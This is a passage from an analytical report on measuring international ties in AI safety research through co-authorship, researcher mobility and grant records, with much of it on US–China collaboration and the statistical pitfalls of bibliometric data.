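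Roytburg and Miller don't code countries either, but somebody could apply their method to countries. This would mean replacing the labels "safety" and "ethics" with "United States" and "China", measuring the share of ties that stay within one country, then shuffling the country labels at random and measuring the share again. The difference between the two shares would show how much national borders affect the choice of co-authors, which a raw count of joint papers can't show.

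### Papers with American and Chinese authors

The most recent direct count of US–China papers covers all of AI. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, the journalist Will Knight examined papers from the NeurIPS conference. He found authors from both American and Chinese institutions on 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 (3.0%) and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%). The difference in share is small enough to be due to chance.

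Knight used Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to write a script that searched the author field for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many results as he could by hand. The script may have missed some institutions, so the true number could be higher.

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that joint research between the two countries on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, although the United States is still China's largest research partner. This finding and WIRED's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because WIRED's two years come well after the peak and ASPI covers many technologies besides AI.

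The NeurIPS count for 2026 may be hard to compare with earlier ones. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the conference's organisers announced in March that they would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions. If such a rule removes Chinese institutions, joint papers with them will disappear from the count even if the researchers keep collaborating and publish elsewhere.

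Counts of co-authored papers across all of AI, not just safety, are higher in larger databases. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), using ETO's data, reports more than 46,000 joint US–China papers in a decade. That is over three times the National Science Board's total for two decades, mainly because ETO draws on more sources and defines AI more broadly. The Board's figures are more useful for judging how much each country depends on the other. About 10% of American AI articles had a Chinese co-author, while about 5% of Chinese AI articles had an American one.

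Those shares don't measure how valuable the work was. Evans, Rahwan and colleagues analysed 5 million AI papers and reached the conclusion in their title, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. But well-known researchers probably find it easier to attract foreign partners, so their joint papers might have had more impact than average anyway.

ETO's *Singapore's no exception* finds that joint AI research with China grew faster than joint AI research with the United States between 2016 and 2021 in all five Asia-Pacific places it covers. Singapore worked more with China throughout. Australia and Japan went from working more with the United States to working more with China, while South Korea and Taiwan still worked more with the United States. These results may not carry over to AI safety, in which the United States specialises more than China does.

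For AI safety itself, the best source is ETO's Country Activity Tracker, an online dashboard that shows which countries publish together. ETO treats AI safety as a separate field in the tracker's data and, like the National Science Board, counts each article once per pair of countries.

ETO leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint articles in a year, because errors in its data could account for numbers that small. In AI safety, this removes most pairs. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, the technical notes of a project that ranks countries, lists 181 rows in ETO's safety file, each covering one pair of countries in one year. The file for all AI has 10,569. If the rows are spread evenly over 2015 to 2025, there are about 16 pairs a year in AI safety and about 960 in all AI.

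A country that wrote 20 safety papers a year with each of five partners would have 100 joint papers a year but no lines. If each partnership grew to 25 papers, five lines would appear at once. The tracker is therefore suitable for studying the largest partnerships, but a foundation looking for promising links between, say, Kenya and Britain would have to search the papers themselves.

The US–China pair should easily exceed the threshold. If 10% of American safety articles had a Chinese co-author, as in AI generally, researchers in the two countries would have written about 250 together in 2024. This is a rough guess, since safety researchers may work with Chinese co-authors more or less often than other AI researchers do.

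### What a shared paper proves

With only a few hundred papers a year, somebody can read the author lists and find out how each tie arose. This is worth doing because the relationships behind US–China papers may be very different from one another.

Two laboratories may have designed an experiment together and divided the work. Most people imagine this kind of tie when they hear that two countries collaborate on AI safety, and a ministry looking for foreign partners would want to find it.

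An international paper may be the work of a supervisor and a former student. For example, a student might finish a doctorate at Berkeley, take a job in Beijing, and publish the last chapter of her thesis with her old adviser. The paper would count as international even though all the work took place in California. A spokesperson for NeurIPS told WIRED that students and advisers often go on collaborating long after the student leaves, and Stanford HAI attributes part of the growth in US–China papers to Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and kept their contacts there. Such ties can grow into real cooperation between laboratories or end with the last joint project.

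Co-authors in different countries may also work for the same company. Microsoft, for example, has long had a research laboratory in Beijing, and a paper by its staff there and in Seattle counts as a US–China paper. The company's managers can decide whether such work continues, so it is weak evidence of trust between independent institutions in the two countries. An official worried about the transfer of knowledge might still care a great deal about the collaboration.

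Co-authors may only have signed the same document. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore agenda include employees of OpenAI and of Huawei, which is under US trade restrictions. A program that doesn't check for this would record a tie between the two companies. But contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and the same is probably true for 2026.

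An analyst can separate many of these cases with simple rules. Leaving out papers with more than 20 authors removes most of the joint statements. Checking whether two authors ever shared an address identifies many supervisors and students, and grouping a company's subsidiaries under one name identifies colleagues. Requiring two or more joint papers removes one-off contacts, though it also removes every new partnership. Some papers include a statement of who did what, which is better evidence than any of these rules.

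### Dialogues that leave few papers

Some of the most important contacts between American and Chinese safety experts produce no papers for an analyst to count. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses a "track II" dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts from the two countries meet unofficially. Edelman had taken part for seven years. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bucknall and colleagues mention, bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries and publish consensus statements. Paper databases don't normally include these statements, although they have signatories.

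Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the US and Chinese governments also agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former officials told him that the talks could help Washington understand China's advances and vulnerabilities. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

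Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel and to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next round set for November.

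A co-authorship map for 2026 would show none of this. It could even suggest that cooperation had declined, if the new NeurIPS rule reduced joint papers in the same year that the governments resumed talks. Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War precedent for this kind of cooperation. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, although the two countries were not close research partners at the time.

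China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* proposes that researchers in the two countries start with joint work on how to govern AI. That work would produce papers that list authors and their affiliations, but most of these papers would be missing from ETO's safety map because its definition of safety research excludes most policy research.

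## Affiliation histories and degrees: who has moved between countries

Some ties between countries exist only because an author moved, so a ministry that wants more such ties might do better to fund fellowships abroad than joint projects. To judge that, it would need to know who has moved, between which countries and when.

To find out who has moved between countries, analysts mainly compare the affiliations on a person's papers over time, or compare the country of her first degree with the country where she works now.

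Changes of affiliation have dates, so they can give a yearly flow. *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021), a study of researchers in Germany, expresses the balance as a rate:

net migration rate = 1,000 × (arrivals − departures in a year) ÷ researchers active in the country

Degrees show the stock of past migrants rather than the yearly flow, because a researcher who left Beijing in 1998 counts the same as one who left in 2024. The method misses everyone who went abroad and came back, but it does catch people who emigrated as students, before they had published anything.

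The published figures describe AI researchers in general or scientists in every field. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI safety researchers.

### Where NeurIPS authors studied and where they work

The best-known use of degrees is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, has since taken it over. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traces the careers of just over 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

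| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

China's share could have grown this much without any researchers returning from abroad, because graduates who never left could account for the whole increase. In 2022, 46% of authors had studied in China and 57% of those worked there, so about 26% of all authors had done both. By 2025, the same calculation gives about 39% (69% of 57%). If the proportion of Chinese graduates working in China had stayed at 57%, the figure would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the increase comes from Chinese graduates making up more of the conference's authors, and the other half from more of those graduates working in China.

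Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. This sounds like one year's migration. It is almost certainly the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. We can check this with the exact sample size, 10,280, which comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), and the more precise workplace shares in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*:

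| | Work there | First degree there | Difference | Reported balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,516 (34.2%) | about 1,340 (13%) | about +2,180 | +2,145 |
| China | 4,174 (40.6%) | about 5,860 (57%) | about −1,690 | −1,729 |

Rounding explains the remaining gaps. If the shares with first degrees from the two countries were 13.3% and 57.4%, the results would match almost exactly.

The American gain is therefore about 2,300 people with foreign first degrees who work in the United States, minus about 150 with American first degrees who work elsewhere. They could have moved at any time in their careers, and the total would be almost the same if nobody had moved in 2025. The total also covers only 40% of one conference's authors, so it doesn't estimate how many AI researchers the country has gained.

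The study's sample also has 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees working in the United States for every one with an American first degree working in China. This ratio compares the sizes of two groups at one point in time and doesn't count moves between the countries. The Carnegie page nevertheless labels it a balance of talent flows, and the news agency IANS, in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had made "the reverse move". Someone with a Chinese first degree who spent ten years at Google in California and then went home is in neither group, while a Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then went home counts as an American researcher in China.

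One side of the ratio is also very small. About 1,800 people in the sample have Chinese first degrees and work outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, only about 60 people with American first degrees would be working in China. The ratio in 2022 was 46 to 1, but that edition used a much smaller sample. If that sample had 92 people with Chinese first degrees in the United States and two with American first degrees in China, a third person in China would have made the ratio 31 to 1. The apparent fall since then may be due to chance.

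Readers can also easily confuse two shares that moved in opposite directions. The proportion of US-based authors with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Among all authors with Chinese first degrees, however, the proportion working outside China fell from 43% to 31%.

### How far to trust the comparison with 2022

The career histories come from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results. Self-reported histories avoid most of the errors databases make when assigning papers to people. But the 2022 edition used a random sample, while the 2025 edition seems to include only authors with full histories. If researchers in China fill in their profiles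 more completely than researchers elsewhere, the 2025 edition will overstate China's share.

The Economist made its own count of NeurIPS 2025 authors, which 凤凰网 also describes, and found that 51% had started out in China. Ma and Yang's figure is 57%. Chance can't explain a six-point gap in a sample of 10,000, so the two counts must cover different authors or use different definitions of where an author started out.

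The American figure for 2022 is uncertain too. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites the same 2022 edition of the tracker but gives the American share as 42%, not 46%. Perhaps the figures differ in whether they include students or in how they count multinational companies by country. If the share was 42% in 2022, it has fallen by 8 points instead of 12.

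China's rise is much too large for these problems to explain, but its lead over the United States is less certain. If 51% of authors had Chinese first degrees and 69% of those worked in China, China's share would be about 36%, close to the American 34%.

The next edition may be harder to compare with earlier ones. The new NeurIPS rule against institutions under US sanctions could reduce the number of authors in China even if no one moves. American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding could take longer to show up because, as IANS notes, many of the researchers decided where to study or work years ago.

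### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, which the tracker doesn't do. The first edition of the tracker drew 175 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019 and recorded where their 675 authors had studied and worked. Exactly 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

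The departure rate is low, about 2% a year. The margin of error on the 87 is around seven percentage points, and probably somewhat more because the tracker sampled whole papers, and co-authors often work together and may make similar choices. An institution counts as American if its headquarters are in the United States, so a researcher who moved from Google in California to Google in London would count as having stayed, and one who left Microsoft's Beijing laboratory for a Chinese company would count as having left.

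Research on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, seems to show the opposite. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and had affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries (at most 126 people), 70.3% had ended up in China.

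Both results can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang chose people by where they were at the start, while Johnston and Zegart chose people by where they worked at the end. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers were in the United States in 2019, and 100 of them had returned to China by 2025. A Chinese company then publishes papers with 24 of the 1,000 as authors, of whom 20 are returnees and four are former interns who now live in California.

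| Whom we follow | People | Now in China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who was in the United States in 2019 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| The company's authors who were there in 2019 | 24 | 20 | 83% |

Few of the 900 who stayed in America could have entered the second group. A study of OpenAI authors who had once worked in China would have the same problem in reverse, presumably finding nearly all of them in the United States.

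Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave", but their sample can't show how common this is. It is much better evidence for their other main finding, that over half of DeepSeek's authors have no recorded affiliation outside China, because that finding is about DeepSeek itself.

The affiliations also look unreliable. An earlier version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), took the career histories of 211 authors from OpenAlex and found 49 with a past or present American affiliation, spread over 65 institutions in 26 states. The institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, FuelCell Energy, and Zero to Three. So many AI engineers are unlikely to have worked in medicine. OpenAlex more likely attached papers by other people with the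 same names to their profiles.

Thirty-one of the 49 had an American affiliation for just one year, which a single misattributed paper is enough to produce. Some supposed departures are doubtful too. Zegart and Johnston cite Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as people who moved from China to the United States and stayed. Both are among the 31 authors who contributed to all five papers DeepSeek had released by then, so they were probably working for the company in China.

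Removing such errors would probably shrink the group with American experience and enlarge the group that never left China. That would strengthen the finding about home-grown talent and weaken the one about American training. Errors could also help explain why, in the 2026 update, how long an author stayed in the United States didn't predict whether they returned, although it included only 13 people with stays of five years or more.

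### Moves in both directions

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) is the largest study of moves by AI researchers between the two countries, but its data end in 2021, so it is now mainly of historical interest. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues identified about 363,000 AI scientists, defined as people with at least three papers, most of them on AI. They counted a move when someone who had published from one country began to publish from another, and they excluded anyone with affiliations in several countries at once.

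One study found that China and the United States were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists, and that both flows had grown. A program that guesses ethnicity from names classed 98.8% of the people moving to the United States, and 96.0% of those moving to China, as having Asian ancestry.

This two-way movement differs greatly from Ma and Yang's 30 to 1, mainly because the methods treat students and returnees differently. A student might finish a first degree at Tsinghua, do a doctorate at Stanford and then become a professor in Beijing. If her first paper comes from Stanford, AlShebli and colleagues miss her departure and record only a move from the United States to China. Ma and Yang record no move, because she took her first degree in China and now works there. If a classmate also publishes first from Stanford but stays there, Ma and Yang count him as a migrant, while AlShebli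 and colleagues record no move. Because many Chinese students do their doctorates in the United States, AlShebli and colleagues' method undercounts moves there relative to moves back.

The study also found that people who had moved to China from the United States were more experienced, more productive and more cited than other AI scientists in China. This is plausible, because a university is more likely to recruit an established professor from abroad than an unknown one. But a profile that wrongly combines two people called Wei Zhang, one in Boston and one in Beijing, would also have unusually many papers and citations. AlShebli and colleagues will have removed some such profiles by excluding people with simultaneous affiliations. Others would remain if one Wei Zhang stopped publishing before the other started.

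### Why rare moves are easy to invent

Even a small error rate can create as many false moves as real ones, because most researchers don't change country in a given year. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 researchers (3%) move abroad, and that the database wrongly shows a move for 3% of the other 970. The analyst then sees 59 moves, of which 29 (49%) never happened.

If *m* is the share of people who really move, *d* the share of real moves that the method detects, and *f* the share of stayers for whom it invents one:

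false share of recorded moves = *f*(1 − *m*) ÷ (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

The example assumes that the method detects every real move (*d* = 1). If it detected only 70%, it would record 21 real moves and 29 false ones, so 58% of the recorded moves would be false.

An error rate of a few per cent is realistic. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) cites an estimate that 1.7% of author profiles in Scopus may contain papers by more than one person. If every such profile produced a false move, our 1,000 researchers would have about 16 false moves and 30 real ones. Not every mixed profile would produce one, since the people whose papers it combines may live in the same country. Mixed profiles are probably more common for common Chinese names, so many of the false moves would be between China and the countries where many Chinese researchers live, above all the United States.

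False moves can greatly inflate a country's counts of departures and arrivals while leaving the net figure accurate. Suppose 20 researchers leave a country in a year and 10 arrive, a net loss of 10. If the database adds 14 false departures and 14 false arrivals, it will show 34 departures and 24 arrivals, but the net loss will still be 10.

Databases can also miss real moves. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) found that 27% of a set of authors had at least one extra profile in Scopus, usually with only one or two papers. Papers by people who move are especially likely to be split across profiles, because the software treats a shared affiliation as evidence that two papers have the same author. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues therefore expect their method to undercount mobility. Missed and false moves can cancel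 out in the total, but the list of movers would still omit some people who moved and include some who didn't.

### How much evidence a move should need

An analyst can remove many false moves by requiring more evidence for each one. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) counts a researcher as having moved only when the same new institution is her first-listed affiliation on two papers in a row. This stops a single misattributed paper or a short visit from counting as a move.

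*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) flags a possible departure when a graduate's papers with foreign addresses outnumber those with American ones in a year. To choose among several such rules, it measured each rule's precision and recall against job histories on ORCID, where researchers list their own posts. Few other studies of mobility test their rule this directly.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, are much stricter. They require at least five years and three papers in one country, then at least the same in another, with no third country between. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, find moves by comparing yearly staff lists from American universities rather than by using papers. They count a move when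 a professor has none of the previous year's employers.

Kavita's career illustrates the drawback of the stricter rules. Suppose she has one paper from Oxford in 2019 and three from San Francisco since 2023, one of which also lists Oxford.

| Study | What counts as a move | Would it find Kavita's? |
|---|---|---|
| AlShebli and colleagues | Papers from one country, then from another, with no simultaneous affiliations | No, because one paper lists both countries |
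| *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* | Her most frequent country in a year changes and the old one disappears | Yes, in 2023 |
| Siraj and colleagues | Same new institution on two papers in a row, at least 10 papers | No, too few papers |
| *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* | Foreign addresses outnumber home ones in a year, at least five papers | No, too few papers |
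| Wu and colleagues | At least five years and three papers in each country | No, too few papers |
| Yan and Ni | No employer in common on two yearly lists of US faculty | No, she has never been on one |

Only one of the six rules finds a move that anybody could read off her CV, and it dates the move two years late.

For a population of 1,000, the trade-off might look like this if a strict rule cut the rate of false moves from 3% to 0.5% but found only 60% of real ones:

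| Rule | Real moves found | False moves | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of country | 30 | 29 | 49% |
| Strict rule | 18 | 5 | 22% |

The strict rule is better for an official who wants examples of people to interview. For estimating the total, the loose rule would give 59 and the strict rule 23, when the true number is 30. An analyst who knows the error rates from a hand-checked sample can correct either figure. Without those rates, she can at least repeat the analysis after removing suspicious profiles, as the 2012 study did by leaving out authors with very few or improbably many papers.

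Publication records cannot show that a move is permanent. Siraj and colleagues found that 27.8% of researchers who began their careers in India later moved abroad, and that 73% of those had no recorded return. They treat the 73% as an upper limit on permanent emigration, because some people left too recently to have come back. Researchers typically left seven years after their first paper, and those who returned did so 12 to 14 years after that paper. Someone who moves home to join a company and stops publishing would also appear never to have returned.

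### What happens to old ties

Two of these studies looked at whether people keep working with colleagues in the country they left, and their results at first seem to disagree. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who hadn't made the move. For scientists who had moved from China to the United States, 42% of later papers had co-authors in China, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists who hadn't moved.

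Wu and colleagues studied 8,179 migrant researchers from all fields and found that collaboration with the country of origin fell sharply after the move and then levelled off, while collaboration with the new country kept growing. They conclude that people tend to form new collaborations where they live instead of maintaining old ones.

Wu and colleagues measure how migrants' collaboration with their old country changes after they move, while AlShebli and colleagues compare migrants with their new colleagues. A migrant's old ties weaken, but she still has many more of them than her new colleagues do. Suppose 90% of a researcher's papers have British co-authors while she lives in Britain, 50% do after she moves to California, and the figure is 3% among her new colleagues who never lived in Britain. Wu and colleagues would report the fall from 90% to 50%, and AlShebli and colleagues the gap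 between 50% and 3%. Wu and colleagues also found that people who had always worked in the destination country rarely collaborated with the migrants' country of origin, which fits the second comparison.

The difference between movers and stayers may partly reflect who moves, since a scientist in Beijing who already has American friends is more likely to get a job offer from Stanford. The first papers after a move may also report work done before it, but that would not explain ties that last for years. AlShebli and colleagues found that ten years after moving to China, scientists still had American co-authors on about 36% of their papers, down from 57% just after the move. For those who had moved to the United States, the share of papers with co-authors in China rose from 45% to 51%.

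Moving within a country changes collaboration as well. Yan and Ni studied 11,535 professors who changed universities in the United States between 2011 and 2020 and found that the share of their co-authors who were new rose by about two percentage points. Some of the increase began before the move.

If migrants account for many US–China papers, the growing share of Chinese graduates who work in China could reduce joint work between the two countries several years from now. A map of current co-authorship would show little sign of this, because people who moved long ago still co-author many of the papers.

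### Following AI safety researchers

*What holds AI safety together?* is the closest thing to a mobility study of AI safety authors, but it sorted changes of affiliation by sector, not by country. Fewer than 10% of the 1,815 authors it covered had changed affiliation, so the number who had changed country may be under 100. With so few real moves, a handful of false ones in the data would noticeably affect the results.

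Figures for AI researchers in general are a poor substitute for figures on safety researchers. Ma and Yang's 69% covers NeurIPS authors working on everything from computer vision to making models cheaper to run. Safety papers come disproportionately from the United States, so a Chinese graduate who wants to work on safety may have more reason to go abroad than one who wants to work on robots. But American companies and agencies may be more reluctant to hire foreigners for safety work that involves dangerous capabilities. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

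Researchers could get a first answer from existing data. The 2026 project that sorted papers from three machine-learning conferences classed 4.2% of them as safety. If the proportion was about the same at NeurIPS 2025, the conference accepted roughly 245 safety papers with over 1,000 authors. Ma and Yang's sample would then contain the career histories of perhaps 400 of those authors. Matching the safety papers to that sample would show where safety authors took their first degrees, where they work now, and how they differ from other authors at the conference.

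That would still be a stock. To measure a flow, an analyst would have to choose a group at the start, such as everyone who published a safety paper in 2021, and find out where each person was in every later year. Choosing the group by where people work now would repeat the problem with the DeepSeek study. OpenReview profiles and CVs would work better than OpenAlex because they include jobs that led to no paper. The analyst would need to record the city where each person works, not the employer's headquarters, and keep a separate category for people she can't find, since counting them as having stayed would underestimate departures.

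She would also have to decide when somebody becomes a safety researcher. A student who leaves Bangalore for a doctorate in computer vision at Berkeley and turns to safety three years later adds to the American stock without having moved as a safety researcher. In stock-and-flow accounting, the student counts as a new entrant to the field, not an arrival from abroad. But a visa official might care most about this case, since the United States would have lost a future safety researcher by refusing the student entry. Counting people who moved before entering the field as well as those who moved afterwards would require tracing everyone's career back to their first degree.

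Even a careful study would support only broad conclusions. If 3% of 1,000 safety researchers changed country each year, there would be about 30 moves a year, with a margin of error of about 11. Five years would give around 150 moves, enough to tell whether many more people go to the United States than leave it, but most pairs of countries would have no more than two moves.

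## Grant records: who funds AI safety research in which country

A new research group often has a grant before it has any papers. Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, in September and October 2025 to lead groups working on AI safety. In February 2026, the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that Britain's science ministry would pay five of the institute's researchers to work full time for two years on whether models can tell when they are being tested. At that point, a map based on papers would still have shown most of the pair's research under their previous employers. It also couldn't have shown that British public money was supporting safety research in Germany, because the project needs no British co-author.

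### What an award record contains

A typical grant record, agreement 515446 in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database, lists the funder (the federal industry department), the recipient (CIFAR, a research charity), the amount (C$27 million), the dates (November 2024 to March 2029), a one-sentence purpose and an address in Toronto. Other databases add an abstract, the investigators' names and any partner organisations.

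An analyst can make two maps from grant records. One shows money, with an arrow from the funder's country to the recipient's country. The other shows partnerships, with a line between any two countries whose organisations take part in the same award, regardless of who pays.

The maps can look quite different. The Tübingen grant adds an arrow from Britain to Germany but no partnership, because all three lead researchers work at the same institute. An AI literacy project that Canada funds through CIFAR adds a partnership between Canada and the United States. CIFAR lists seven people on it: three at Canadian institutions, two at Cornell University, and one each at the Californian organisations FAR.AI and Goodfire. The list doesn't show whether any Canadian money crossed the border.

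Partners on a grant have agreed to work together before the project starts, unlike some people who sign a consensus paper. But some partners only write a letter of support, and grant records rarely show which ones.

### Four public databases

Governments differ greatly in how much they publish about foreign partners:

| Database | Who normally appears | Foreign partners | Their share of the money |
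|---|---|---|---|
| CORDIS (European Union) | Every participating organisation, with its address | Yes | Yes, if the EU pays them |
| Award Search (US National Science Foundation) | The recipient institution and its investigators | Only if the abstract mentions them | No |
| Gateway to Research (UK Research and Innovation) | The lead organisation, investigators and partners | Usually | Rarely for university grants |
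| National Natural Science Foundation of China | The lead researcher and institution | Mostly in the titles of joint programmes | No |

These differences alone would make European safety research look more international than American safety research. If a German and a French laboratory work together on an EU project, CORDIS lists both. If a laboratory at Berkeley works with one in Paris on a project funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the French partner may appear nowhere in the award record. NSF often splits a project between several American universities and makes a separate award to each, so a count of awards can include the same project three or four times. When an American university passes part of its award to a foreign one, the payment may appear in USAspending, a separate database of federal spending.

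Outsiders looking for Chinese grants also have to search in Chinese, so the double meaning of *anquan* ("safety" and "security") is a problem here too. Chinese ministries and city governments pay for AI research as well, so even a perfect search of the National Natural Science Foundation's grant records would find only some of the public money.

Gateway to Research covers UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils, but it misses some of the largest British safety programmes, which other parts of government run. *Safeguarded AI* has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is independent of UKRI. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has several schemes of its own. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends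 on. *Grants*, also from the institute, describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Anyone who searched only Gateway to Research might greatly underestimate Britain's spending on AI safety, and would probably miss much of the money it sends abroad.

### One European consortium, counted three ways

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is an EU-funded network of universities, institutes and companies. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, coordinates it. ELSA's entry in Research.fi, Finland's national research database, lists the participants, their countries and their funding. It shows €3,430,875 for CISPA but gives no amounts for the British and Swiss participants.

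Here is how three of the countries appear under different ways of counting:

| Country | Awards, by coordinator | Participants | EU money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | At least 1 | At least €3,430,875 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | At least 1 | None listed |
| Switzerland | 0 | At least 1 | None listed |

Counting awards by coordinator makes ELSA, an international network, look like a purely German project. Counting participants includes Britain and Switzerland but gives an organisation with a minor role as much weight as CISPA, the coordinator. Counting EU funding leaves the two countries out again, although their researchers are doing part of the work. Neither country was a full member of the EU's research programme when ELSA began, and their governments generally paid for their own participants in such projects. A complete map of the money would therefore need British and Swiss records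 as well as the EU's. It would also have to link those records as one project, since the British part may have its own UKRI grant number and look like a separate domestic award.

The euro figures are more precise than most because CORDIS reports each participant's "net" contribution, which excludes money that goes to a linked organisation, and credits that money to the linked organisation instead. But a coordinator's share may still include the cost of running the network, so CISPA's €3.4 million is probably a poor measure of how much more research it does than the other participants.

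Copies of a record can also go out of date. According to CISPA, ELSA runs until August 2026, but the Finnish entry still gives its end date as 2025. A count of active awards in early 2026 would include or omit ELSA depending on the source used.

How the field is defined also affects funding comparisons. One of ELSA's three research programmes is about privacy, and ETO leaves most privacy research out of its safety corpus. To compare ELSA's funding with ETO's count of papers, an analyst would have to estimate how much of the money pays for the other two programmes.

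A keyword search can return projects that aren't about AI safety. Many European safety projects describe their aim as "trustworthy" AI, but the word also appears in CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*, the record of a €10.7 million project about running AI on local devices instead of in distant data centres. The project has 29 participants, so including it by mistake would add 406 pairs of organisations to a map of partnerships.

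The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a researcher can work on safety without using the word. The title of one safety award that CIFAR funded in 2026 begins "Scaling laws, data distributions, and learning dynamics" and goes on to mention simulated data from particle physics. No sensible list of safety keywords would match it. Starting from a safety programme's list of awards avoids this problem but misses safety projects funded by general science funds.

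### Foundations and other private funders

Nobody seems to have published a study of how AI safety money moves between countries. Existing comparisons of funders are mostly guides for grant applicants. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, gives a rare estimate of one funder's spending. It puts Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest charitable funder in the field.

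Coefficient Giving publishes the recipient, amount and a short description for many of its grants, but often not the place. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for the Fund for Alignment Research so that the researcher Ethan Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. It later recommended $463,693 over 18 months for the same team, with a similar description. Neither description gives a country. Readers could look up the organisation's registered address, but the engineers may have worked in another country.

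Some grants aren't public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used Coefficient Giving's public grants to describe its spending, and its writer did not know how much the private ones came to. If funders are more likely to keep a grant private when the recipient works in a country where foreign money attracts suspicion, the missing grants would be concentrated in those countries.

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the organisation behind the fund has closed it and opened a successor, whose grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Their grant records are especially useful for finding people early in their careers, who have no publications or laboratory. These grants are also the hardest to map, because a record of a grant to a named person for six months of alignment research may not show where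 she lives, and the Long-Term Future Fund let some recipients remain anonymous.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables list each project separately from the charity that receives the money on its behalf, so a reader can see when they differ. The other two sources could usefully do the same. Much of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped to found Skype, but the fund is American. Its grants could therefore start in either Estonia or the United States on the map, depending on whether the map is meant to show where the wealth comes from or where people decide how to spend it.

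Companies also give grants jointly. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, including Apollo Research in London and the California Institute of Technology. The fund has several donors, so its money is hard to assign to one country.

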